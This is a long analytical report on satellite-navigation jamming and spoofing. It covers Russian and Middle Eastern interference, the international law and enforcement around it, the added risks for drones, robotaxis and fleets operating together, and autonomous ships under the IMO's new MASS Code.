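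The drone-defence explanation fits several of the sites. Drones damaged Russian military aircraft at the Soltsy and Pskov air bases in August 2023, and the six states name both places as sources of interference. There are nuclear power stations near St Petersburg and in the Smolensk and Rostov regions. The interference also affects Russia's own traffic, including the cruise ship that left an unreadable track off Sochi.

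Defence against drones explains the interference from Kaliningrad less well. When Lithuania complained about a source there, Russia gave nuclear power stations as its main example of what needed protection, but Kaliningrad has no working one. The exclave borders only Poland, Lithuania and the sea, so a drone from Ukraine could not reach it overland without crossing a NATO country. Russia has important bases in Kaliningrad, and its commanders may fear NATO or drones launched from ships. That could explain why they keep the equipment there, but it is a weaker reason to use it every day.

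In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Todd Humphreys thinks some of Russia's jamming and spoofing is offensive, though he accepts that much of it is tied to the war in Ukraine. He considers a defensive purpose less likely where the source is far from the front, as in Kaliningrad or near the Estonian border. He adds that some techniques "seem to be specially designed to disrupt Western aviation".

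Distance from the front is weak evidence of intent, because long-range drones can threaten places far behind it. Drones have hit Pskov, for example, which is close to the Estonian border. Published measurements of a signal that affected airliners but would be little use against drones would be much better evidence. If anything, the public measurements suggest that the interference is aimed at drones. Humphreys himself says that aircraft receivers use only the basic civil GPS signal, but the six states found interference with all four satellite systems, including Russia's own GLONASS. Interfering with all four makes more sense against drones, which may use any of them.

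Interference with communications satellites is better evidence that Russia is willing to disrupt civilian services. Sweden told the Board that interference with one of its satellites began in March 2024 and later caused disruptions of up to ten hours. Measurements placed the source in Kaliningrad and Crimea. The signal has to be aimed at the satellite, so spillover from drone defence is not a plausible cause. Russia said that military equipment might be responsible, and objected that the satellites were helping a third country's armed forces. The case makes deliberate pressure on the Baltic states easier to believe, but doesn't show that the GNSS interference is part of it.

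The public evidence best supports the view that Russia is indifferent to the effects on its neighbours, which it has known about for well over a year. In March 2026, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reported that the interference had grown more intense, that it now reached receivers on the ground, and that half of it was spoofing in some areas. They concluded that it was systematic and deliberate. Its persistence shows that Russia accepts the harm, but a state that wanted only to stop drones and cared little about its neighbours might behave the same way. Proving a further aim would probably require Russian orders, or a comparison of transmission records with records of drone alerts.

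### Two politicians' flights

On 31 August 2025, a plane carrying European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen landed safely at Plovdiv, Bulgaria. The next day, her spokesperson confirmed "that there was GPS jamming" and said that the Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia, according to Fortune's *Russia suspected of jamming navigation on European Commission president's plane, official says* (2025).

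The tracking service Flightradar24 soon cast doubt on the claim, reporting that the plane's transponder had shown good GPS signal quality from take-off to landing. According to Brussels Signal's *Did von der Leyen's plane really suffer from GPS jamming* (2025), the flight took 1 hour 57 minutes, nine minutes longer than scheduled. Bulgaria's transport minister then said that civil and military records contained no evidence of jamming. The prime minister ruled out only "prolonged" interference, a narrower denial than the transport minister's. According to heise online's *Bulgaria*, the government changed its position several times that day and in the end said it suspected Russia after all. Nilsson-Julien and Jones (2025) found that experts were divided, with some still supporting the allegation that Russia had spoofed the plane.

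Euronews (2025) reported that the pilot's conversation with the control tower mentioned "minor issues" with GPS but not Russia. The minister said that EASA still had to examine the aircraft's computers. A convincing counterfeit signal could also receive a high quality rating, but spoofing should have left a visible jump or drift in the track. The nine-minute delay is weak evidence, since flights often run that late. The evidence may be consistent with a brief receiver problem, but it does not support the Commission's account of jamming and gives no reason to think that anyone targeted the plane.

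The British defence secretary, John Healey, flew home from Estonia on 21 May 2026 in a Royal Air Force jet that lost its satellite signal soon after he boarded and flew without it all the way to Britain. The pilots used inertial navigation, and some cockpit displays malfunctioned. Foreign Policy's *The Epidemic of GPS Jamming* (2026), which relies on reporting by *The Times*, attributes the loss of signal to jamming that was "likely" Russian.

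Probably no one jammed the aircraft for the whole flight. By the horizon formula, a ground source can reach a high-flying jet only from less than 500 km away, so no source on Russian soil could have affected the aircraft over the North Sea. More likely, the receiver failed to recover, as happened on some of the transatlantic flights that SkAI followed.

Healey's presence also doesn't suggest that his flight was targeted. If interference affects 27.4% of flights, as it did in April 2025, then two or three of every ten ministerial flights through the region will have trouble by chance. Newspapers report these flights and ignore the rest. The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) reports that a Spanish military jet carrying the country's defence minister had a similar disturbance in September 2025. The case for targeting would be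 stronger if ministers' aircraft lost GPS noticeably more often than others on the same routes at the same times.

### Interference at home

A state that disrupts its own ports and airports probably has a defensive reason. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), Humphreys suggests that Gulf states may be directing interference towards their own shores to divert Iranian-designed Shahed drones, even though it also disrupts their own air traffic, shipping and delivery drivers. "They'll do it, just like Israel did," he says. The Gulf states have not confirmed his inference.

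Israel's case is better documented because Jordan and Egypt complained to the ITU. At first, Israel said it had found no source in its territory that matched the complaints. It met both neighbours in Geneva on 10 July 2025. Afterwards, it promised to transmit only in response to an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no longer than 15 minutes at a time. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* records that no further complaints followed and that the Board considered the matter resolved before the end of the year.

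The lack of complaints does not prove that the interference stopped, and Israel's undertaking predates the war that began in February 2026. Still, Israel and Russia gave much the same reason for interfering, but only Israel agreed to a limit that its neighbours could check. The same limit might not suit Russia, which has to watch a much longer border for drones that may come at any hour, but Russia has not offered one of its own.

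Interference can also come from a military exercise in a country at peace. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages. Aircraft over the nearby Channel Islands had trouble too, and fixed reference stations on land recorded disturbances within the same hour. The affected area was more than 100 miles across. One container ship's AIS briefly showed a speed of over 100 knots, and another vessel's AIS stopped for nearly an hour. All the ships reached port safely.

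Six days later, the local harbour safety committee recorded in its minutes that a GPS test was the likely cause. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, think it was a scheduled test at the Point Mugu military range, but concede that they cannot be certain from the data. They describe the position jumps as consistent with spoofing, but noise can also make a receiver report wild positions, so the jumps are a poor guide to the type of signal.

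The US Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of GPS tests, which must have made this one easier to identify. Haley and Goward suspect that many mariners had not known about it. European regulators want similar coordination. Their draft, described in techUK's *ECC Recommendation on GNSS jamming/spoofing operations*, calls for government users of jamming and spoofing equipment to work with aviation, maritime and radio authorities to reduce the risk to others. That would help with planned tests, but an air defence unit can't give advance notice when it responds to a surprise attack.

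### The ban on harmful interference and its military exception

Article 45 of the ITU Constitution, the agency's founding treaty, sets the basic rule: states must operate all radio stations, "whatever their purpose", without causing harmful interference to the services of other members. Whether interference is harmful depends on its effect on those services, and interference that endangers radionavigation qualifies. A state can therefore break the rule without intending to harm civilians.

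The ITU's Radio Regulations are also binding and set more specific duties. They forbid unnecessary transmissions and false or misleading signals, and the Board regards both jamming and spoofing as direct violations. A state that learns that one of its stations is interfering with a safety service must promptly investigate, correct the problem and reply. The ban on misleading signals also covers a ship that broadcasts a false AIS position. In that case the offender is the crew or the owner, and the country where the ship is registered is mainly responsible for taking action.

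Russia relies on Article 48 of the ITU Constitution, which leaves states "their entire freedom" over military radio installations. Lithuania replied by citing the article's next paragraph, which says that these installations must follow measures to prevent harmful interference. But that paragraph requires this only "so far as possible". Article 48 therefore gives Russia less freedom than Russia claims, but it does not ban all military interference that crosses a border. Whether Russia is complying depends largely on whether it could protect the same sites with shorter or better-confined transmissions.

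The six states take a stricter view, arguing that a state may deny access to GNSS for its defence only within its own territory, and must not affect neighbouring countries or the airspace over the high seas. This rule would be clear but very hard to follow, because interference from the ground reaches so far at an airliner's height that a small country could hardly jam at all without breaking it.

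In July 2025 the Board recorded that Russia had deliberately interfered with GNSS receivers "as a means of protecting its infrastructure", which largely accepts the Russian account. The Board did not need to settle Russia's motives, because it held that a war between two nations did not entitle either of them to ignore its obligations to other countries and endanger lives there. One member, Cheng, was more sympathetic. He called the interference a forced measure arising from the situation in the region, and wanted all the countries concerned to cooperate in reducing it.

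### The Chicago Convention and the ICAO Assembly

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, is the main treaty on international civil aviation. It predates satellites and has no article on jamming, so the ICAO Council relied on the treaty's general commitment to safety. The Council also cited a 2022 Assembly resolution that urged states not to jam or spoof civil aviation.

Under Article 54(k), the Council must report to the Assembly any state that has broken the Convention and failed to act within a reasonable time after notice. The Council's president wrote to Russia on 7 July 2025 and gave it 30 days to respond. Russia did not answer, although it defended itself before the ITU that month. On 2 September the Council decided to report Russia. On 3 October, ICAO announced that the Assembly had condemned Russia and North Korea in separate resolutions for infractions of the Convention.

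Russia might have had a legal argument under Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in war, and also in a national emergency if they notify the Council. It is doubtful that this allows a state at war to endanger flights over countries that are not fighting, and the Council had no Russian argument to consider.

The Assembly's decision establishes, for ICAO, that the interference came from Russian territory and broke the Convention. The Assembly did not find that Russia was trying to harm civil aviation. Politics played some part in how it treated Russia, which also failed to win back a seat on the Council. The Star attributes that defeat partly to pressure from the United States. But the politics have little bearing on the evidence of where the signals came from, which Russia does not dispute.

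### Proportionality in war

The law of armed conflict would treat the same interference differently, because it allows military operations that may harm civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The best-known version of the rule is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. As customary law, the rule also binds states that never joined the protocol, such as Israel and the United States.

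Interference may not always count as an attack. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and many lawyers would not include jamming that only delays flights or forces crews to use other instruments. Interference does count if the people responsible can foresee that it will cause an aircraft to crash or a tanker to run aground. Even when it is not an attack, they still have a more general duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations.

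If a drone is approaching a nuclear power station and ten minutes of jamming is likely to stop it, the advantage is large, and a few airliners switching to inertial navigation would not make the jamming disproportionate. If a military unit jams all month in case a drone appears, it gains less from each hour while the risk to civilians keeps growing. The Israeli undertaking reflects this reasoning because it requires an imminent threat and sets a time limit.

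The law of armed conflict forbids attacks aimed at civilians whatever the military advantage, so proportionality cannot justify them. Intent therefore matters more under that law than under the ITU's rules. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is also harder in the Baltic, where those at risk include passengers over Finland and Sweden, which are not parties to the war.

### Why nobody can order a state to stop

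The ITU, ICAO and the IMO issued a joint statement in March 2025, signed by all three secretaries-general. According to MarineLink's *UN Agencies Call for Protection of Satellite Navigation* (2025), they asked states to do five things:

- protect satellite navigation from interference that affects civilian and humanitarian operations
- make the systems that depend on it more resilient
- keep conventional navigation aids as a backup
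- improve cooperation between civilian regulators and defence authorities
- set up thorough reporting of interference.

The statement gave existing duties more political weight but provided no way to enforce them. In July, the Board noted that interference had continued despite the statement.

All three agencies depend on governments to carry out their decisions. The Radio Regulations Board can urge a state to comply, arrange meetings and publish the case, as it now does on a dedicated web page. Its powers are limited even over the frequencies the ITU registers. In a dispute about unauthorised Starlink terminals in Iran, the Board acknowledged in March 2026 that it could not suspend a satellite system's frequency assignments even when the responsible country had failed to comply. Under the ITU's treaties, arbitration is compulsory only between states that have signed an optional protocol.

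ICAO has "no policing powers", according to The Watch. The six states could go further than the Assembly's condemnation and start a formal dispute under another part of the Chicago Convention, with a possible appeal to the International Court of Justice. A state that defaults can lose its vote in ICAO. That would embarrass Russia, but only Russia could switch off the transmitters. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures, but Russia can veto them.

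Complaints have worked when the state responsible was willing to cooperate. Israel had reasons to keep good relations with Jordan and Egypt, and it could accept limits on its interference without giving up the defence it wanted. Russia considers its interference necessary for as long as the attacks continue, and it has little goodwill left to lose with the six states that complained.

On 21 May 2026, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee addressed the largest recent dispute over shipping by condemning Iran's attacks on ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz. The vote was 59 to 2, with Iran and Russia against and 33 abstentions. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), mentions drones, missiles and sea mines, but not GNSS interference. It also demands that Iran refrain from "otherwise interfering with international navigation", which, read broadly,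 might cover jamming.

One possible reason for the omission is that the attacks had killed at least 11 seafarers, whereas nobody has shown that interference killed any. There may also have been a diplomatic reason. Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all voted for the resolution, and if Humphreys is right about the Gulf states, a condemnation of interference could have applied to some of them.

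## Whether autonomy makes interference more dangerous

Interference has disrupted a great many flights and voyages but has caused few proven accidents, and crews get much of the credit. It seems to follow that taking the crew away would make interference more dangerous. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Autonomous vehicles use the same GNSS signals as crewed ones.
2. Military interference reaches the places where they operate.
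3. Accidents have been rare largely because people noticed implausible positions and navigated by other means.
4. Autonomous systems have no equally good check.

Therefore the same interference would do more harm to autonomous vehicles than to crewed ones.

The argument works fairly well for small drones but much less well for a single robotaxi. It also leaves out what happens when many vehicles fail at once, which may be the larger danger.

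### How far autonomous vehicles rely on GNSS

Small drones rely on GNSS the most. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) have no other navigation source for following a route, staying inside a permitted area or returning home. Limits on weight and battery power make it hard to carry a backup.

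Self-driving cars need to know which lane they are in, and ordinary GNSS is not accurate enough for that. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, explain that these cars typically use GNSS or vision with a detailed map, and rely heavily on combining several sensors. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, maps an area in advance and then matches live sensor data to the map. It does this "instead of relying solely on external data such as GPS", which does not specify how much its cars still use GPS.

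Some vessels can also navigate without GNSS, at least over short distances. *Drone Carrier* (2025) describes a field test off Abu Dhabi in which an autonomous vessel approached and docked with a target ship after the team had removed every GPS antenna, including the one on the vessel's drone. The test area covered three square kilometres and contained seven other vessels. Removing the antennas imitates jamming but not spoofing, so a vessel that passed this test might still follow a false GNSS position.

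### Interference where they operate

Autonomous vehicles already operate amid military interference in the Gulf. Autogo began commercial robotaxi rides on Yas Island, Abu Dhabi, on 13 March 2026, two weeks into the war with Iran. The National (2026) reported that satellite navigation was showing wrong locations in seven countries, including the United Arab Emirates, and that this had become a challenge for Autogo. The company says its cars check GPS against cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and discard false signals. During a ride by the newspaper's reporter, the safety officer never touched the steering wheel. However, one ride is weak evidence, and the account of how the cars handle false signals comes from the operator.

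Other operators did suspend services, but apparently for different reasons. According to Yicai Global's *China's Top Three Robotaxi Firms Suspend Some Services in Middle East*, WeRide moved its Dubai cars into indoor car parks, and an employee there spoke of attacks and falling debris. Baidu's Apollo Go suspended testing across the Emirates but kept its commercial service running in Abu Dhabi. Semafor's *Gulf countries roll out more autonomous taxis* (2026) reported that Uber and WeRide had launched fully driverless rides in Dubai by early April. The interference evidently did not make robotaxis unusable, though these fleets are too small and new to show how often it might cause an accident.

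Cars and low-flying drones are also much less exposed than airliners, because the horizon blocks signals from distant transmitters. A robotaxi in a city 100 km from a ground transmitter would usually be out of range while the aircraft overhead lost satellite positioning.

### How much crews have caught

Crews have caught many false positions, but accidents may be rare for other reasons. Most of the affected aircraft and ships were far from anything they could hit, and controllers were watching many of the aircraft by radar. The errors were also often obvious. An officer will notice when a ship's position jumps thousands of kilometres, but any program that checks for impossible speeds will also detect the jump. Past incidents show that people can spot large errors, but not that they do so better than software.

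People have also missed errors. Some aircraft turned off course, and their crews did not notice until a controller told them. IALA's *Resilient Position, Navigation and Timing (PNT)* (2023), a guideline from the international body for marine navigation aids, warns that a ship's navigator may not notice a false position that is only slightly wrong or changes slowly. Errors that nobody noticed and that had no consequences went unreported, so the known cases probably overstate how often crews catch errors.

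Raymaker and colleagues consider the clean lines and circles in their ship data "plausible enough to be followed", and think spoofing leaves crews few practical alternatives. This is too pessimistic near a coast, where crews can still use radar and compass bearings. But the fewer alternatives a crew has, the less protection a ship loses by sailing without a crew.

Crews have one advantage because they can use information from outside the navigation system. A pilot can look at a wristwatch, ask a controller for a position or remember that a war is under way. An autonomous vehicle has only the sensors and information sources its designers included.

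### How software responds to a false position

Software ought to be good at this kind of checking. It can compare sensors many times a second for the whole trip, and it will not mute an annoying alarm as a person might. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also note that a false reading from one sensor does harm only if it passes the comparison with the others and changes how the vehicle moves. How well this works depends on what other data the software can compare with GNSS.

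A receiver's own status does not reliably show whether its position is correct. In *Experimental Evaluation of GNSS Receiver Vulnerability to Spoofing and Jamming*, most of the receivers tested kept reporting a valid fix while their positions moved to a false location, and all but one accepted the false position within tens of seconds.

The raw signal contains more useful evidence of spoofing. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) used about 158,000 observations from an autonomous aircraft and 69,000 from ground vehicles, some from normal reception and some from spoofing tests. Features such as signal strength and the consistency of the measured distances helped distinguish spoofed signals from normal ones, but subtler spoofing looked more like normal reception.

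Inertial sensors give a more independent comparison, though cheap ones are noisy. In *Response Characteristics of Key Filtering Parameters and Applicability of Interference Detection*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) added simulated false positions to data recorded on a road vehicle. Sudden jumps stood out whatever the quality of the inertial sensors, but noise from low-grade sensors could hide a gradual error.

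Recorded data are limited because the vehicle cannot react. In reality, the autopilot steers by the false position, which changes what all the other sensors measure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation*, simulated this whole loop for a small drone with GNSS, stereo cameras and inertial sensors.

The drone's cameras and inertial sensors tracked its movement well for a short time, but without GNSS their estimate drifted by more than 10 metres in a little over two minutes. The drone's software therefore uses GNSS to correct the drift. If a false GNSS position moves slowly away from the true one, the software treats the growing gap as camera drift and corrects the camera estimate to match. Both estimates are then wrong, but they agree, so the detector, which looks for disagreement, misses the false position. Hybrid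 inertial units on airliners have much the same weakness.

The researchers' solution was to hold each GNSS position back for several seconds before letting it correct anything. During that time, a detector adds up the disagreement with the camera estimate and raises an alarm if the total grows too large. The software then throws away the suspect positions before they have done any damage. These were the results for the slowest false drift in the tests, with 100 simulated flights for each setting:

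| Delay before using GNSS | Flights with spoofing detected | False alarms in normal flights | Typical position error in normal flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No effective detection | 3% or less | 0.47 m |
| 10 seconds | 96% | About 3% | 1.40 m |
| 15 seconds | 100% | About 3% | 1.85 m |
| 20 seconds | 100% | 10–20% | 2.19 m |

A delay of 10 to 15 seconds makes a useless check a good one, but it also makes the position error three to four times as large when nothing is wrong. An extra metre of error hardly matters for a drone in open air, but it would matter for a car that has to stay in its lane.

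The false alarms are a bigger problem than the 3% rate suggests. The simulated spoofed flights lasted about two minutes each. If the normal flights were about as long, that rate means roughly one false alarm per hour of flying. An operator with twenty drones in the air would get one every three or four minutes. Few operators would tolerate that if each alarm made a drone land.

The evidence from hardware is limited so far. The researchers reproduced the main effects on a real drone, but only on an indoor test bench, with signals fed through a cable. They also warn that the method needs reliable cameras, which can fail in poor light or a featureless scene. Both conditions occur over open water at night. IABG (2025), a German company that sells such tests, also warns of undetected position drift in automated driving and calls for tests of whole systems.

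Software's ability to match a human officer's check on GNSS depends on the vehicle. A robotaxi that matches lidar to a stored map has a reference that does not drift and may not need GNSS to correct it, and it probably checks its position better than a tired officer would. Most small drones have no comparable check.

Even for drones, the conclusion that autonomy makes interference more dangerous assumes that each failure does as much damage as it would with a crew. A 25 kg drone that comes down in a field usually hurts nobody, and an uncrewed ship puts no crew at risk. The people at risk are mostly outside the vehicle, so the harm depends on where the vehicle is when it fails.

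### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, a single event disables systems that were supposed to be independent. It may disable each one directly, or its effects may spread from one system to the next. Some engineering standards call the second case a cascading failure and treat it separately, but in both cases the backup is unavailable when the vehicle needs it.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a vehicle has two ways of finding its position, and each fails on a fraction p of trips. Let β be the share of those failures that come from an event that disables both. The chance of losing both on the same trip is then approximately

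P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each system fails on one trip in 1,000 and the failures are independent (β = 0), the vehicle loses both on one trip in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), it loses both on about one trip in 10,000, a hundred times as often. For two GNSS receivers near a military transmitter, β is close to 1, and the second receiver adds almost no protection.

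Several functions of an autonomous vehicle may take their data from one receiver. Suppose a delivery vehicle's receiver accepts a counterfeit signal that gives it the wrong time and a position 400 metres too far east:

| Function | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Position | The vehicle's route starts from the wrong street |
| Clock | Sensor readings and messages carry the wrong time |
| Map matching | The software loads the wrong part of the map, and the cameras and lidar find nothing that fits |
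| Geofence (a boundary in software) | The vehicle crosses a real boundary, or stops where it is allowed to go |
| Traffic reports | Other vehicles and traffic managers receive the wrong location |
| Remote operator's display | The vehicle appears 400 metres from where it is |

The map-matching failure resembles one on airliners, in which the navigation computer uses a false position to choose its ground beacons. The car's cameras and lidar work properly, but the software compares their data with a map of the wrong place. A car that has tracked its own movement since the start of the trip needs GNSS less to choose the map section, so the risk is probably greatest when the car starts up or restarts.

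Traffic reports are known to be vulnerable to spoofing. Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, tested commercial equipment that lets vehicles exchange messages with roadside units. The vehicle's unit passed false GNSS positions to the roadside unit, and neither unit detected that they were false.

Drones have a similar problem with Remote ID, a broadcast of identity and position that US rules require. According to Sharifi and colleagues, the planned traffic management system for drones will depend on these broadcasts, and the position normally comes from GPS, as it does for the geofence. A spoofed drone could therefore fly into a prohibited area while its broadcast showed it outside, and anyone relying on Remote ID to keep drones out would miss it.

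A remote operator may also fail to notice that a vehicle's reported position is false. If the operator's map and the vehicle use the same receiver, they will agree even when the position is wrong. Live video of a street sign would be a better check.

Using several satellite constellations helps when one system fails, but it does not solve the problem of interference. According to IALA's guideline, Galileo failed for seven days in July 2019 and GLONASS for ten hours in April 2014. A receiver that could also use GPS would have kept working through both failures, because separate organisations run the systems and a fault in one does not spread to the others. Interference, however, occurs at the receiver, which usually picks up faint signals from all four constellations through a single antenna, on the same or nearby frequencies. The six Baltic states found interference with all four.

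IALA says that using more constellations makes a receiver harder to spoof, but that additional satellites alone will not make it robust against jamming and spoofing. It recommends combining navigation sources that work in different ways.

### Twenty vehicles that stop together

A false signal can also mislead a whole fleet at once if the vehicles run the same software. Suppose the signal reaches twenty vehicles, each with a 90% chance of detecting it. If the vehicles have crews who react independently, the signal will mislead two of them on average and almost never all twenty. If they all run the same software, and detection depends only on the kind of signal, the average is still two, but there is a 90% chance that the signal misleads none of them and a 10% chance that it misleads them all.

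Human crews may respond to interference in similar ways because they share training and equipment, and autonomous vehicles may respond differently from one another because those on different streets receive slightly different signals. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) cites research in which the outcome for a swarm of autonomous vehicles depended on whether spoofing affected all of them or only some.

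Detecting the interference may not avoid the problem, because the vehicles may all react in the same way. When an autonomous system can no longer operate normally, it enters a fallback state that its designers consider safe. A car may pull over or stop, and a drone may hover, land or fly home.

In a hypothetical case, one company has twenty robotaxis in a port district at rush hour when a nearby air defence unit starts jamming. The cars could continue with lidar and maps, but as a precaution the company has set them to stop and request help if GNSS fails, so all twenty stop within seconds. Three are on the only bridge out of the district, and others are in narrow streets where nothing can pass. The company has two remote operators on duty, and each car takes three minutes to deal with, so the last one waits half an hour. Some cars cannot move until the operators have moved the one in front.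 Meanwhile, ambulances may be heading towards the port and residents away from it because of the attack that prompted the jamming.

Each car did what its designers intended. Stopping is safe for one car because traffic can go round it and a remote operator is free to help. When twenty cars stop together, they block the traffic and the operators are busy. Other fallback states also become less safe when many vehicles use them at once. Twenty drones that arrive home together may collide, and spoofed drones may fly to the wrong place. A ship that stops in a busy channel obstructs the ships behind it, which may also be trying to stop.

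Nothing like this is publicly known to have happened to a large fleet because of GNSS interference, but it has happened for other reasons. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. So many requests came in together that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

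The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the outage could leave cars both needing help and unable to reach it. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them may require moving particular cars first. This is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

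Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at once. Gioino (2026) reported that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The San Francisco stoppage is a closer parallel to interference, because an outside event there affected all the cars at once and each responded more or less as designed.

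Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. An operator could likewise alert its whole fleet when GNSS is unreliable in an area, so that cars with good maps stop using GNSS there and drive on. Raymaker and colleagues argue that spoofing at sea is predictable enough in many regions for ships to receive such warnings before they arrive. An operator could also send no more vehicles into an affected area than its staff can rescue at once, and stagger the vehicles' return to service.

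Running different software on different vehicles would make them less likely to all fail together, but the operator would have to test and maintain every version. The operator would also lose one of the main advantages of a uniform fleet, that the same fix works for every vehicle.

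## Autonomous and remotely operated ships

When satellite positions fail, crews fall back on radar and compasses. On a ship with nobody aboard, software or people ashore would have to do that work. Few ships sail without anyone aboard yet. The IMO's term, maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), means any ship that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction", which includes ships with a full crew. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) says attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president of ABS, an American classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them.

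### What the ships use satellite positions for

The navigation software uses the ship's GNSS position to steer along a route, as an autopilot in track mode does. GNSS also supplies the position in the ship's AIS broadcasts and the timestamps on its logs and messages to shore.

Collision avoidance depends less directly on GNSS, because radar and cameras can locate other ships without it. But the software also needs the ship's position on the chart, because the right manoeuvre depends on whether the ship is in a traffic lane and how deep the water is on either side. If that position is false, the software could steer the ship clear of another vessel but towards a shoal.

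Some ships also use GNSS for station keeping, which means holding a fixed point with thrusters, for example while waiting for a berth. If the reported position drifts north, the thrusters push the ship south.

An inertial system could replace satellite navigation for a while. *Satellite navigation vulnerabilites and alternative solutions*, from Tallinn University of Technology, describes work on an experimental vessel whose autopilot is meant to run without GNSS. The autopilot combines motion sensors with a mathematical model of how the ship behaves, but like any inertial system it needs an accurate starting position, which unnoticed spoofing could corrupt.

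### Ships in service and on trial

The best-documented examples are two 200-metre Russian ferries, the *Marshal Rokossovsky* and the *General Chernyakhovsky*. They sail the 518 nautical miles (959 km) between Ust-Luga, on the Gulf of Finland, and Baltiysk, in Kaliningrad. According to a Russian paper for UNCTAD (2024), the UN's trade and development body, each ferry had operated remotely for more than 1,500 hours since November 2023.

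*Practical experience on Autonomous Navigation in the Russian Federation* (Chernyshov, 2024) describes Rosmorport's ferries as autonomous ships in commercial operation. They are autonomous only in the IMO's broad sense of the term. Rosmorport (2023) said that staff ashore would control the *General Chernyakhovsky* on the open-sea part of a voyage to Kaliningrad in December 2023. It explains that the ferries' certificates allow remote control at sea, and manual control with software advice in narrow waters and when entering port. A crew stays on board to take over in an emergency.

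Russia's first autonomous ferries had covered more than 150,000 nautical miles by October 2024, according to SeaNews' *Первые в России автономные паромы прошли более 150 тыс. морских миль* (2024). That total probably includes many miles under manual control.

The six Baltic states located sources of interference near both ends of the route. In late June and July 2025, the Gdynia researchers' shipborne sensor near Kaliningrad recorded just over four days of spoofing in total, including nearly 30 continuous hours. Sea and Job gives these figures from *GNSS Interference Monitoring in the Baltic Sea* (2025), by GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University. The ferries' passage takes about 35 hours at 15 knots.

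No known public report describes interference with either ferry or any other named autonomous ship in service. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because the ferries' crews could have dealt with it by ordinary means and Russia has little reason to publicise the effects of its transmitters on its own ships.

Other projects are smaller or at an earlier stage. Norway's *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship, began carrying fertiliser along a short stretch of the southern coast in 2022, with a crew aboard. Japan has told the IMO about trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres under its MEGURI 2040 project. The definition of MASS is too broad for a worldwide total to be meaningful, but The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes non mandatory safety code for autonomous ships* rightly calls autonomous ships "still in their infancy".

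### The MASS Code and its timetable

In May 2026 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the first worldwide rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, generally those of 500 gross tonnage and above on international voyages. It does not cover warships, government ships on non-commercial service or high-speed craft. The IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable.

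The two Russian ferries perhaps have the greatest known exposure to interference of any autonomous ships. Their regular route is between Russian ports, so it is not an international voyage, and the Code does not cover them unless Russia chooses to apply it. The Code also does not cover the *Yara Birkeland* on its Norwegian route unless Norway chooses to apply it.

The Code is voluntary for now. IMO (2026) gives the voluntary period as at least two years, but the planned timetable makes it five and a half:

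| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Voluntary Code takes effect |
| 14–18 December 2026 | Committee meets to plan an "experience-building phase", in which states report how the Code works |
| 2028 | Drafting of the mandatory version begins |
| By 1 July 2030 | Committee adopts the mandatory version |
| 1 January 2032 | Mandatory version enters into force through a new SOLAS chapter |

The later steps come from MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, and the December dates come from IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The session has not begun as of early December.

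The dates after 2026 may well slip. According to IACS (2026), the association of classification societies, the voluntary Code was earlier planned for adoption at the committee's 110th session, in 2025. Adoption took a year longer, but the date for the mandatory version stayed at 2032. At the May session, several delegations called that date unrealistic and suggested 2036. The IMO kept its 2030 target for adopting the mandatory version but accepted that it might have to revisit that target.

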